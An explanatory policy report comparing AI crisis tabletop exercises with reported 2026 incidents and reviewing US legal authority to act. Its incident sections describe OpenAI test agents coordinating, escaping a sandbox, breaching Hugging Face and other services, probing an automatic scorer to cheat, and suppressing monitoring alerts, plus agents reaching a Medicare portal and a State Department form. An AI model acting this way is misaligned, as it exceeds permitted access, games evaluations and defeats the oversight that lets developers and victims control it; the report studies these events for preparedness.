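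The gap matters even more in Two Moonshots, where the second turn depends on a company's claim. Girven says industry leaders have played RAND's games, and their knowledge must have helped. But an executive who plays the Treasury Secretary does not have to defend the company's interests or decide what it reveals. In the CSIS exercise, too, the politicians decided how closely to work with infrastructure companies, and none of the published accounts mentions a company representative taking part.

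Another RAND game, described in *Inverted Rook* (2026), includes some of the missing players. It brings infrastructure operators together with national security officials and emergency managers to deal with disruption at home during a war abroad. If a power company can spare someone for such a game, an AI developer probably can too, but it is less clear whether that person would tell the government everything it needed to know.

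## What happened when one developer controlled the simulated AI?

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France rehearsed a crisis over one company's AI model. They depended on that company for information and for much of the response, but they all played cabinet members, so none represented the company. Other games include players who represent AI developers, but they mostly simulate a race to build powerful AI rather than an emergency.

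### FlowGPT and its rival

Shamir and colleagues developed the three European sessions in a programme involving RAND Europe, UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The organisers based the two-turn exercise on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks.

In the first turn, criminals exploit FlowGPT on a large scale. It is one of the most advanced models available, and the state has publicly backed and partly funded its developer. This funding gives the cabinet some leverage to press the developer to block users, add safeguards or suspend the model.

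In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints, which removes the leverage that came from one developer controlling the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals manage 100 serious break-ins a week with FlowGPT and would manage only 20 without any such model. Suspending FlowGPT would then prevent 80 break-ins a week for as long as the suspension lasts. But if the criminals can switch to the open-weight model within a week, the suspension would prevent at most 80 break-ins in total, while FlowGPT's legitimate customers would lose access for the whole suspension.

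There may be a case for leaving FlowGPT running under tighter controls in the second turn. Police can use the logs left by criminals who stay with it, but would lose that evidence if the criminals moved to their own copies of the rival model. Legitimate customers who lose FlowGPT may also move to the rival, which has fewer safeguards.

All of this assumes that the rival model is just as capable. If criminals could manage only 70 break-ins a week with the rival, suspending FlowGPT would still prevent 30 a week after they switched. The cabinet would therefore need a quick and reliable comparison of the two models.

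The players' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Restricting access does little once criminals have their own copies of the model. Simulating attacks on a hospital is useful whichever model the attacker has, but it is more useful before a crisis than during one because the hospital needs time to fix the weaknesses found.

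The cabinet also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. Sharing widely is more attractive in the second turn, because criminals anywhere can run the open-weight model. But a hostile government that learns how the attacks work could copy them. Participants found international negotiations too slow during the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

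### No agreed threshold for a national crisis

Participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had not agreed how fast and large AI-enabled attacks had to become before a routine operational problem counted as a national crisis. Criminals attack hospitals and companies all the time, so a serious increase in cyber-crime may at first look like normal variation. Participants therefore wanted to agree on thresholds in advance.

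A good threshold is hard to write. The government could count attacks in which criminals used AI, but neither the victim nor the developer can easily identify such attacks alone. It could instead measure effects, such as the number of regions where hospitals have turned ambulances away. These are easier to observe, but patients may already have been harmed by the time the threshold is reached.

Two thresholds would ease the problem. The ministry, the cyber-security agency and the developer could meet when a low threshold was crossed, such as an unexplained doubling of serious intrusions in a week. Ministers would wait for a higher one, based on effects, before seeking a suspension. A false alarm at the lower level would take up an afternoon for a few people, whereas a mistaken suspension could disrupt thousands of organisations.

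Written thresholds would not end all disagreement. The American agencies in Cyber Storm IX had a severity scale and still disagreed about the rating. Someone also needs the authority to decide that an incident has crossed the threshold, preferably without a cabinet debate.

### Relying on the developer's risk assessment

The cabinet had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks independently, so it relied on assessments that the developer volunteered. Shamir and colleagues point out that these could be biased. The developer had an interest in persuading ministers that the problem was small.

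Even an honest developer could mislead ministers by reporting a small percentage. Suppose it says that criminals use 0.1 percent of FlowGPT's two million accounts. That is 2,000 accounts, and if the developer's filters recognise only one criminal account in four, the real number is 8,000. A minister who hears only the percentage cannot tell how many accounts are involved, and may not know to ask how the developer tested its filters.

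Participants wanted both independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks and a structured way for developers to share information with government. Government testers with access to FlowGPT could measure how much it helps an attacker, but only the developer's logs could help show how many criminals are using it and whom they are attacking. A government with all the logs but no testers would struggle to judge whether a new safeguard worked. Testers could study the open-weight rival without anyone's permission, but there would be no central logs to request.

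UK AISI helped develop the exercises, and its job is to test AI models for the British government, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The scenario also made the conclusion likely, because it put the cabinet in a crisis where the developer knew far more than the government. But players in RAND's American games wanted much the same capacity in quite different scenarios, and any of the three governments could check for the underlying problem today by asking its own experts whether they could evaluate an advanced model within 48 hours.

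### Acting against a national champion

FlowGPT's developer was a national champion, a company that a government supports because it considers the company important to the country's economy or security. The cabinet had publicly backed the developer, so acting against it would mean admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage.

In a simple model of the decision, let *h* be the harm that suspending FlowGPT would prevent, *e* the economic cost of the suspension, and *p* the political damage to ministers from admitting that they had made a mistake. If the government had no ties to the developer, it would suspend FlowGPT when *h* is greater than *e*. If the developer is its champion, it suspends FlowGPT only when *h* is greater than *e + p*. When *h* is between *e* and *e + p*, ministers leave the champion's model running even though they would have suspended the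 same model from another company.

For example, suppose suspending the model would prevent €100 million of harm and cost the economy €70 million. The government should suspend it. But if ministers would pay up to €50 million to avoid the embarrassment, they will leave it running, because the suspension costs them the equivalent of €120 million.

Some reluctance to suspend a champion's model is justified, however. The model may be widely used in public services because the government promoted it, and suspending it would then do more damage. This means a larger *e*, which ministers are right to take into account. But ministers who want to avoid embarrassment can easily exaggerate *e*, and outsiders may not be able to check.

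Thresholds agreed in advance would also help here. A minister who suspends the model because the incident has crossed a published threshold can say that the plan worked, which makes *p* smaller. Public reassurances early in the crisis make *p* larger, because the minister later has to retract them.

The sessions may have understated the problem because senior officials played the ministers. A real minister might have announced the company's funding on television and would have to face voters afterwards, and so might have hesitated longer. But a politician whose rivals had arranged the funding might have been glad to act.

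Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. This is sensible, but it works better before a grant is awarded, when the government can ask the developer to accept conditions such as handing over relevant logs within 12 hours, giving government testers access and keeping a named person on call. A threat to withdraw the money during a crisis is much less convincing, because carrying it out could weaken the company whose engineers the government needs that week.

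RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, in which a company claims to have built AGI and asks for support, shows how a government could quickly come to back a national champion. The government can best set conditions when the company makes that request. Girven lists ways of engaging with leading AI developers among the needs that recurred in the scenario. But Predd and colleagues report that the players' responses depended on how much time they thought they had. A government that thinks it has only months may pay the company before negotiating conditions.

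Many governments would face the opposite problem, since the model would come from a foreign company they had never funded. A Dutch cabinet dealing with an American developer would have little to be embarrassed about, but it would have no grant to attach conditions to. It might have to ask the US government for help or use its leverage as a customer.

### Advice for exposed organisations

Participants found specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence. A hospital can do little with the news that criminals are attacking people with AI unless it also learns which systems to check immediately, which connections it can safely cut and whom to call if it finds an intruder.

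To send such a message, the government has to know who is most exposed. But national agencies had no baseline assessment of how vulnerable critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the cabinet could not decide whom to help first. The American players in Robot Insurgency had also lacked such an assessment. Participants in Europe wanted agencies to review their cyber-defences systematically before a crisis.

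The developer could fill part of the gap, because its logs may show which kinds of organisation criminals are asking about. Ministers might then have to choose between warning those organisations immediately and waiting until the developer has checked its findings. An early warning could reach the wrong people or tip off the criminals, but a late one might be useless.

The preference for specific advice is plausible, but it came from people who would send the warnings. No one in the cabinet had to act on one by deciding whether to disconnect a hospital's laboratory. Network staff at a few real hospitals could test a draft warning in an hour by reading it and explaining what they would do.

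Participants also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting preparations. Britain's spending on pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 partly supports this view. But a cyber-defence review that begins after the attacks comes too late to protect the first victims.

### Games in which someone plays the developer

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about possible AI futures in which some players represent states and others AI developers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. It reports that companies sided with their own states and that government policy was slow and reactive.

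Intelligence Rising simulates competition to develop AI more than emergency response, so a developer that is loyal to its government in that exercise might still obstruct the FlowGPT cabinet. A company and its government both want the company to move faster in a race against a foreign rival, but during an incident the government may want the company to stop, which can lose it customers and expose it to lawsuits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the difficulty of aligning corporate and national interests among their main findings.

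The finding about slow governments is more relevant, because a government that regulates only after something goes wrong will enter a crisis with whatever powers and contacts it already has. The facilitators also gained far more experience from 43 games than they could have from three sessions. However, the findings are their impressions, not a count of how often each company cooperated. The paper first appeared in October 2024, so the games also took place before players could draw on the AI incidents of 2026.

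The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise that can last more than six hours. It too is mainly about competition to develop AI and efforts to control or pause it. Players represent governments, leading AI developers and people working on AI safety, and one person plays the AI. This player draws the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, some compatible with human interests and others not. By contrast, no one plays FlowGPT, which is a tool that criminals misuse.

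In one session of the AI Futures exercise, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily after it led an international agreement to pause development. In another session, China's government was the competent and worried one, while the developers and other players behaved much as participants expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. A participant in both sessions thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

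This is probably because many of the leading developers are American. The US government can give them orders, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, but the Chinese government cannot. A Dutch cabinet would have a similar problem with an American model. Two sessions are weak evidence, though, because the players and their luck may have differed as much as the scenario did. Another participant also found the simulation hard to trust because the game master has to decide quickly what comes of each inventive move.

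RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario comes closer to emergency response because it uses the Day After format. Players act as business and civil society leaders dealing with problems caused by AI, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026), a short notice on a discussion website. RAND's report on economic disruption gives only a combined number of games for this scenario and another, Economic Crisis.

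In those games, players repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling powerful AI could resist oversight, gain control of political processes and accumulate enough wealth to destabilise democratic government. The companies in Intelligence Rising were loyal to their governments, but the two results are compatible, because a company might support its government against China and still fight that government's attempts to regulate it. The worries are also players' opinions about companies, so we can't infer from them what someone playing a chief executive would do when a minister asks for the logs.

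RAND recommends that governments write playbooks for managing relationships with dominant AI companies, covering actions from sharing information to intervening in an emergency. With such a playbook, the FlowGPT cabinet might first have asked for logs, then invoked the conditions of the developer's grant, and considered a compulsory suspension only if both failed. Ministers would then have had options between trusting the developer they had backed and turning against it.

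Companies can prepare without waiting for a government playbook. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, existing research and five RAND exercises to recommend what businesses and civil society should do. It calls for leading developers to have separate teams for AI risk and formal routes for passing problems to senior staff. An engineer who notices criminals using a model would then know whom to tell, and a ministry would be more likely to hear about it early.

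Cibralic and colleagues advise smaller organisations that use AI to put a named executive in charge, keep an inventory of where they use it, and have a way for humans to take over in important applications. If the ambulance services in the hospital session had done this, ministers could have learned within an hour which services relied on the model and which could manage without it. Cibralic and colleagues also want large customers, investors and insurers to reward developers for managing risks well. An insurer could similarly charge a hospital less if its dispatchers had practised working a night without the model.

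## How did the real AI incidents of 2026 compare with the drills?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had directed them to attack it. The breach is the best documented of several incidents that year in which agents under test reached outside organisations, so we can now compare what participants concluded from the drills with real events. The comparison is limited because none of these incidents was a national emergency. They show how companies noticed trouble and whom they told, but no cabinet had to decide whether to suspend a model that hospitals depended on.

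### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, played a smaller part. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

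The timeline below combines dates from METR, OpenAI's August technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
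| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber-security tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system attacked it and that it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
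| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood researchers start work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face found and removed the intruding agents and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents they were. The company suggested in its announcement that the attacker might be using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. Both explanations assume that a person was misusing a model.

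OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know what colleagues had seen in May. The leaders repaired the weakness they had found, and the tests resumed two days later.

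Some of this is easier to criticise in hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* also cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for employees to watch everything.

OpenAI identified its agents by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, the victim. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, but it is unclear when anyone recognised that this evidence pointed to OpenAI.

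The date of the two companies' first contact is in dispute. OpenAI says it was 17 July, but four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that the companies did not communicate until 20 July. OpenAI said that Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Both accounts could be true if the 17 July message was a routine customer enquiry that never reached the people Reuters interviewed.

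The events of 19 July also show how fast such an incident can develop. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

### Who told the authorities and the other victims

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business. Hugging Face had reported an unknown attacker, but the attack turned out to come from the models of OpenAI, a company it would soon be working with. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

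It is less clear what OpenAI told the government. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* quotes a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring events. On 23 July, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified the federal agencies responsible for cyber-security. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI had not replied. OpenAI's description of its initial response names outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood and affected companies, but no government agency. A technical report might omit such contacts, so this does not prove that OpenAI contacted no agency. Still, OpenAI and Hugging Face each led their own response, and none of these accounts describes a public body coordinating them.

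OpenAI had taken part in CISA's exercise in Reston two years earlier, but any contacts it made there would have been useless between 13 and 19 July, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

Other affected organisations became known later. On 28 July, an executive at the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to say that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners directly.

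In the Modal case, the agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal's servers. Modal has said its own platform was not compromised. The customer suffered the intrusion, Modal ran the servers and OpenAI held the agents' records, so each had only part of the information. Resellers had caused a similar problem in Cyber Storm IX.

### What the outside investigators could examine

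OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood researchers for two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

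On 21 July, OpenAI explained the attack by saying that the models were looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found out which company was responsible, but the public waited more than six weeks for this explanation of the motive.

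METR's investigation did not cover who knew what and when, how OpenAI had investigated, or what the company planned to fix, so most of the timeline depends on OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

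METR has since argued for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. In an emergency, officials would need those facts within hours.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI needed nine days to find every copy of the research model in use, even though it had built the model and owned the records. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the model and closely related ones, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that was receiving little traffic.

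Wider pauses followed. In August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026).

These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that nothing stopped the run automatically. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI then announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

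The pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop work even when doing so hurts its own interests considerably. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do in the situation posed by the FlowGPT exercise, where suspending the model would cut off its customers. No hospital relied on OpenAI's research model, so switching it off mainly hurt OpenAI.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Notification took much longer in Australia. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access. According to IBTimes UK, the California complaint covers incidents at Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes allegations about foreign government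 databases that hold sensitive health information.

If the discovery came on 1 August, it took 44 days to find the access and another 40 to tell the government. If it came on 31 August, it took 74 days to find the access and 10 to report it. Detection therefore took more than half of the delay in either case, but even 10 days is long for a health service that may need to check records and warn patients. For example, an agency that kept its access logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save those from 18 June.

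Hugging Face could defend itself because it noticed the attack in progress. An agency that did not notice would depend entirely on the developer to find and report the access. A hearing followed in October, more than three months after the access, so participants could only review the delay.

### Other tests and the role of contractors

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost track of some of its tests. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

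The testing firm Irregular had a role in several of the 2026 cases. If a contractor runs a test on its own servers, it may hold the logs and be able to stop the run, while the developer controls the model. Each could assume that the other was watching, so the contract would have to specify who monitors the agents, who may stop them and who contacts any victim. Published accounts of the exercises described earlier don't mention a player who represented a testing contractor.

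### The later inquiries

In September, Republican Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Several state attorneys general have also said they are investigating.

On 16 November, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the attacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but told investigators about more than 80. The larger figure counts losses of control during tests, not successful attacks, and no court has yet examined the claims.

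An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure supports his point that the problem is common, but doesn't address the complaint about how OpenAI handled it. In September, OpenAI had published a framework in which it promised to disclose incidents even when their significance was uncertain. If Bonta's figures are right, most of the known incidents were still not public two months later.

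### How the drills' findings held up

Attribution was slow, as in RAND's games, but it mattered for a different reason. Players in Robot Insurgency could not choose a policy towards China until they knew who had attacked. Hugging Face could close the weakness, rebuild its servers and replace its credentials without knowing who was responsible, which supports the players' search for "no-regret" measures. But the agents were still running inside OpenAI, and nobody could be sure of stopping the attack at its source until someone connected them to it.

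The response depended partly on the developer. Only OpenAI could end the tests, lock away the model and give METR the agents' records. But Hugging Face protected its own systems without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI needed the victim's evidence to confirm its suspicion. European players had worried about relying on information that a developer volunteered. The gap between 27 and more than 80 incidents would justify that worry if a court confirms it.

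In the real incidents, thresholds were missing at a lower level than in the exercises. The FlowGPT players had no agreed point at which cyber-attacks became a national crisis, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether to interrupt a test. The company now plans to define which model behaviours require escalation, and who may pause work, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. The hospital session involved the same dispute, but here it arises within a single company. According to the allegation about 20 September, detecting the escape did not stop it, which suggests that crossing a threshold should also trigger an automatic response.

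Communication failed inside OpenAI, where what one team saw in May did not reach the leaders handling a related incident in July. Wasil and colleagues had imagined a failure at a later stage, with employees who did not know whom in government to call. A list of government contacts would not have helped OpenAI, because the people who might have used it didn't have the information.

These matches are weak evidence that the exercises predict events well, because slow attribution and poor communication would appear in almost any badly handled incident. The choices that made the exercises distinctive, such as whether to confront China or suspend a national champion's model, did not arise in 2026.

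### Problems that players had not practised

In the hospital session and the FlowGPT exercise, the players know from the start which company's model is involved. On 14 July, however, OpenAI could honestly have told an official that it knew of no attack by its models. The longest delay came before anyone knew there was anything to stop. A ministry that asks every developer whether its systems are responsible therefore also needs to know how each developer checked.

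The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, which created another difficulty. The developer in the hospital session could look for criminal accounts and block them, but the agents in the real attack were not customers, so OpenAI had to search its own research systems. Outsiders might not have known that the model existed.

Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate. It tried to use hosted commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model on its own servers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. This differs from the FlowGPT crisis, which an open-weight model made harder to manage.

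The responders on 19 July had an alert to act on, but agents may also interfere with alerts. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The closest parallel in the exercises is the one Robot Insurgency run in which players suspected that the agents had compromised the networks needed for the response.

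## Who has legal authority to act in an AI incident?

In the incidents of 2026, developers decided for themselves when to stop their models and whom to tell. A government needs legal power to make such decisions itself. In the hospital session, the ministry might want to demand the developer's logs, require it to report further break-ins, order it to restrict the model, send police to seize a server, or coordinate everyone else's work. The powers to do these things usually come from different laws and often belong to different public bodies.

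Lawmakers have made the most progress on requiring reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body and treats incident response separately. The laws also separate the two. Several governments now require developers to report incidents to a specific office, but few have decided who acts on those reports.

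### How the United States divides the work

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides the federal response to a cyber-attack among three agencies. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, investigates the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, helps victims protect their systems and looks for others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence provides intelligence. A company under attack manages its own recovery, normally without government involvement.

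In the hospital session, the FBI would look for the criminals, CISA would help the hospitals, and intelligence agencies would check whether a foreign government was involved. None of them would have the job of deciding whether the model stays on. The directive divides work among agencies but gives them no new power over companies.

The directive also assumes that the affected company is a victim. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was the victim, but OpenAI held most of the evidence and could shut the agents down. Under the directive, the government generally lets the affected company decide how to notify other companies and the public. If officials treated the developer as the affected company, they would leave these notices to the company with the most reason to delay them. An incident without any hacking, such as an agent making unauthorised payments, might not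 fall under the directive.

CISA still relied on the directive in December 2024, when it published a draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The directive names a centre for intelligence support, but in August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to fold that centre into other parts of her office. A president can also replace such a directive without publishing the new one, so exercise organisers should ask the National Security Council what currently applies.

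The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The plan called for NIST to work with industry on standards and response frameworks, and for changes to CISA's playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs would consult their AI officers and CAISI. Defence, homeland security and intelligence officials would also encourage companies to share information about weaknesses in AI systems.

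These tasks improve the response to cyber-attacks that involve AI, but they do not settle who leads when a model causes harm without an attacker. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering revised guidance with a Part A for cyber-security incidents and a "possible Part B" for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

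### What federal officials can compel

Federal officials have many ways to demand information, but few are fast. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to answer questions, and prosecutors can obtain subpoenas. In an emergency, the quickest route may be for the company to share information voluntarily. The Stored Communications Act lets certain online services give customers' records to the government without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If the Act covers an AI developer's logs, which is less settled than for email, the company could send them within an hour. If it refused, the government would have to go to court.

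The FBI can enter premises and seize servers with a search warrant, and sometimes act on computers remotely. In April 2021, a court allowed it to remove malicious programs from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners. But a judge needs probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred, and the main federal hacking law punishes people who gain access intentionally. If an AI agent acted without instructions, there may be no person who intended the access. This hardly matters early on, because an unexplained break-in looks like a crime. It matters more once the developer has shown that nobody told the agent to do it, which may be when investigators want to search the developer's servers.

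No federal statute clearly gives officials a general power to switch off an American company's model. The FTC can ask a court for an injunction if it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports, but neither power was designed for a domestic emergency. The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that the government will demand a suspension and that a developer may comply, but not whether officials could force an unwilling company to withdraw a model that hospitals already depend on.

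Emergency laws offer other possibilities, although Congress wrote them for different problems.

| Law | What it allows | Why it may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The President can put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, allocate services and facilities, and demand information from industry | Its main purpose is to obtain goods and services, so using it to stop a service is harder to justify; Congress also grants most of the powers for limited periods |
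| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President can block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The President can close or take over facilities for wire communication | This requires a proclaimed state or threat of war, and a data centre that runs a model may not count as such a facility |
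| Stafford Act | The federal government can send money, staff and supplies in a disaster or emergency | It provides help but no power to make a company suspend its product |

In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order is a much stronger precedent for demanding information than for ordering a shutdown.

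Which laws the government can use may also depend on who is responsible. RAND's players in Robot Insurgency did not know whether China, terrorists or rogue AI agents had attacked Los Angeles. If it was China, the President could plausibly use his powers over foreign property and perhaps wartime communications. If the agents had escaped from an American company, both powers would be difficult to use. The committee could not choose a response because of this uncertainty, and its lawyers would have been unable to advise which responses were legal.

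### Limits on the armed forces

The armed forces have useful skills but can rarely use them to enforce the law at home. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Another law requires the Defense Department to keep service members from taking a direct part in searches and seizures, with exceptions. Soldiers therefore could not ordinarily seize a data centre's servers, though they could lend the FBI equipment and give it expert advice.

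A military commander can respond immediately to a civil authority's request when lives are at risk and there is no time to seek approval. But Defense Department policy does not let commanders use this authority to impose orders on civilians. The Insurrection Act is a larger exception. It lets the President send troops to put down a rebellion or domestic violence that prevents enforcement of the law. Congress wrote the Act with people in mind, so a lawyer would have to argue that it also covers software.

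These limits make the Army's April 2026 exercise a poor guide to a crisis at a private developer, because the players were defending the Army's own networks, where it clearly has authority to act.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to controls on their models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that sets out four layers of controls and audits. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work.

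Government officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. None of these dates is a deadline for reporting an incident.

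The accord could still help in an emergency. Auditors who already know a developer's systems could check its claims faster than strangers, if their contract allows them to talk to the government. But an official cannot use the accord to make a company suspend a model. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the agreement seems to carry no legal force.

### The Super Intelligence Force

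President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defence under-secretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Trump did not specify the group's authority in his announcement, as El Cronista pointed out. Any power it has to compel a company must therefore come from its members' agencies, such as the FTC, which can demand information.

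Its first case involved Anthropic, which was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. In May and August, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

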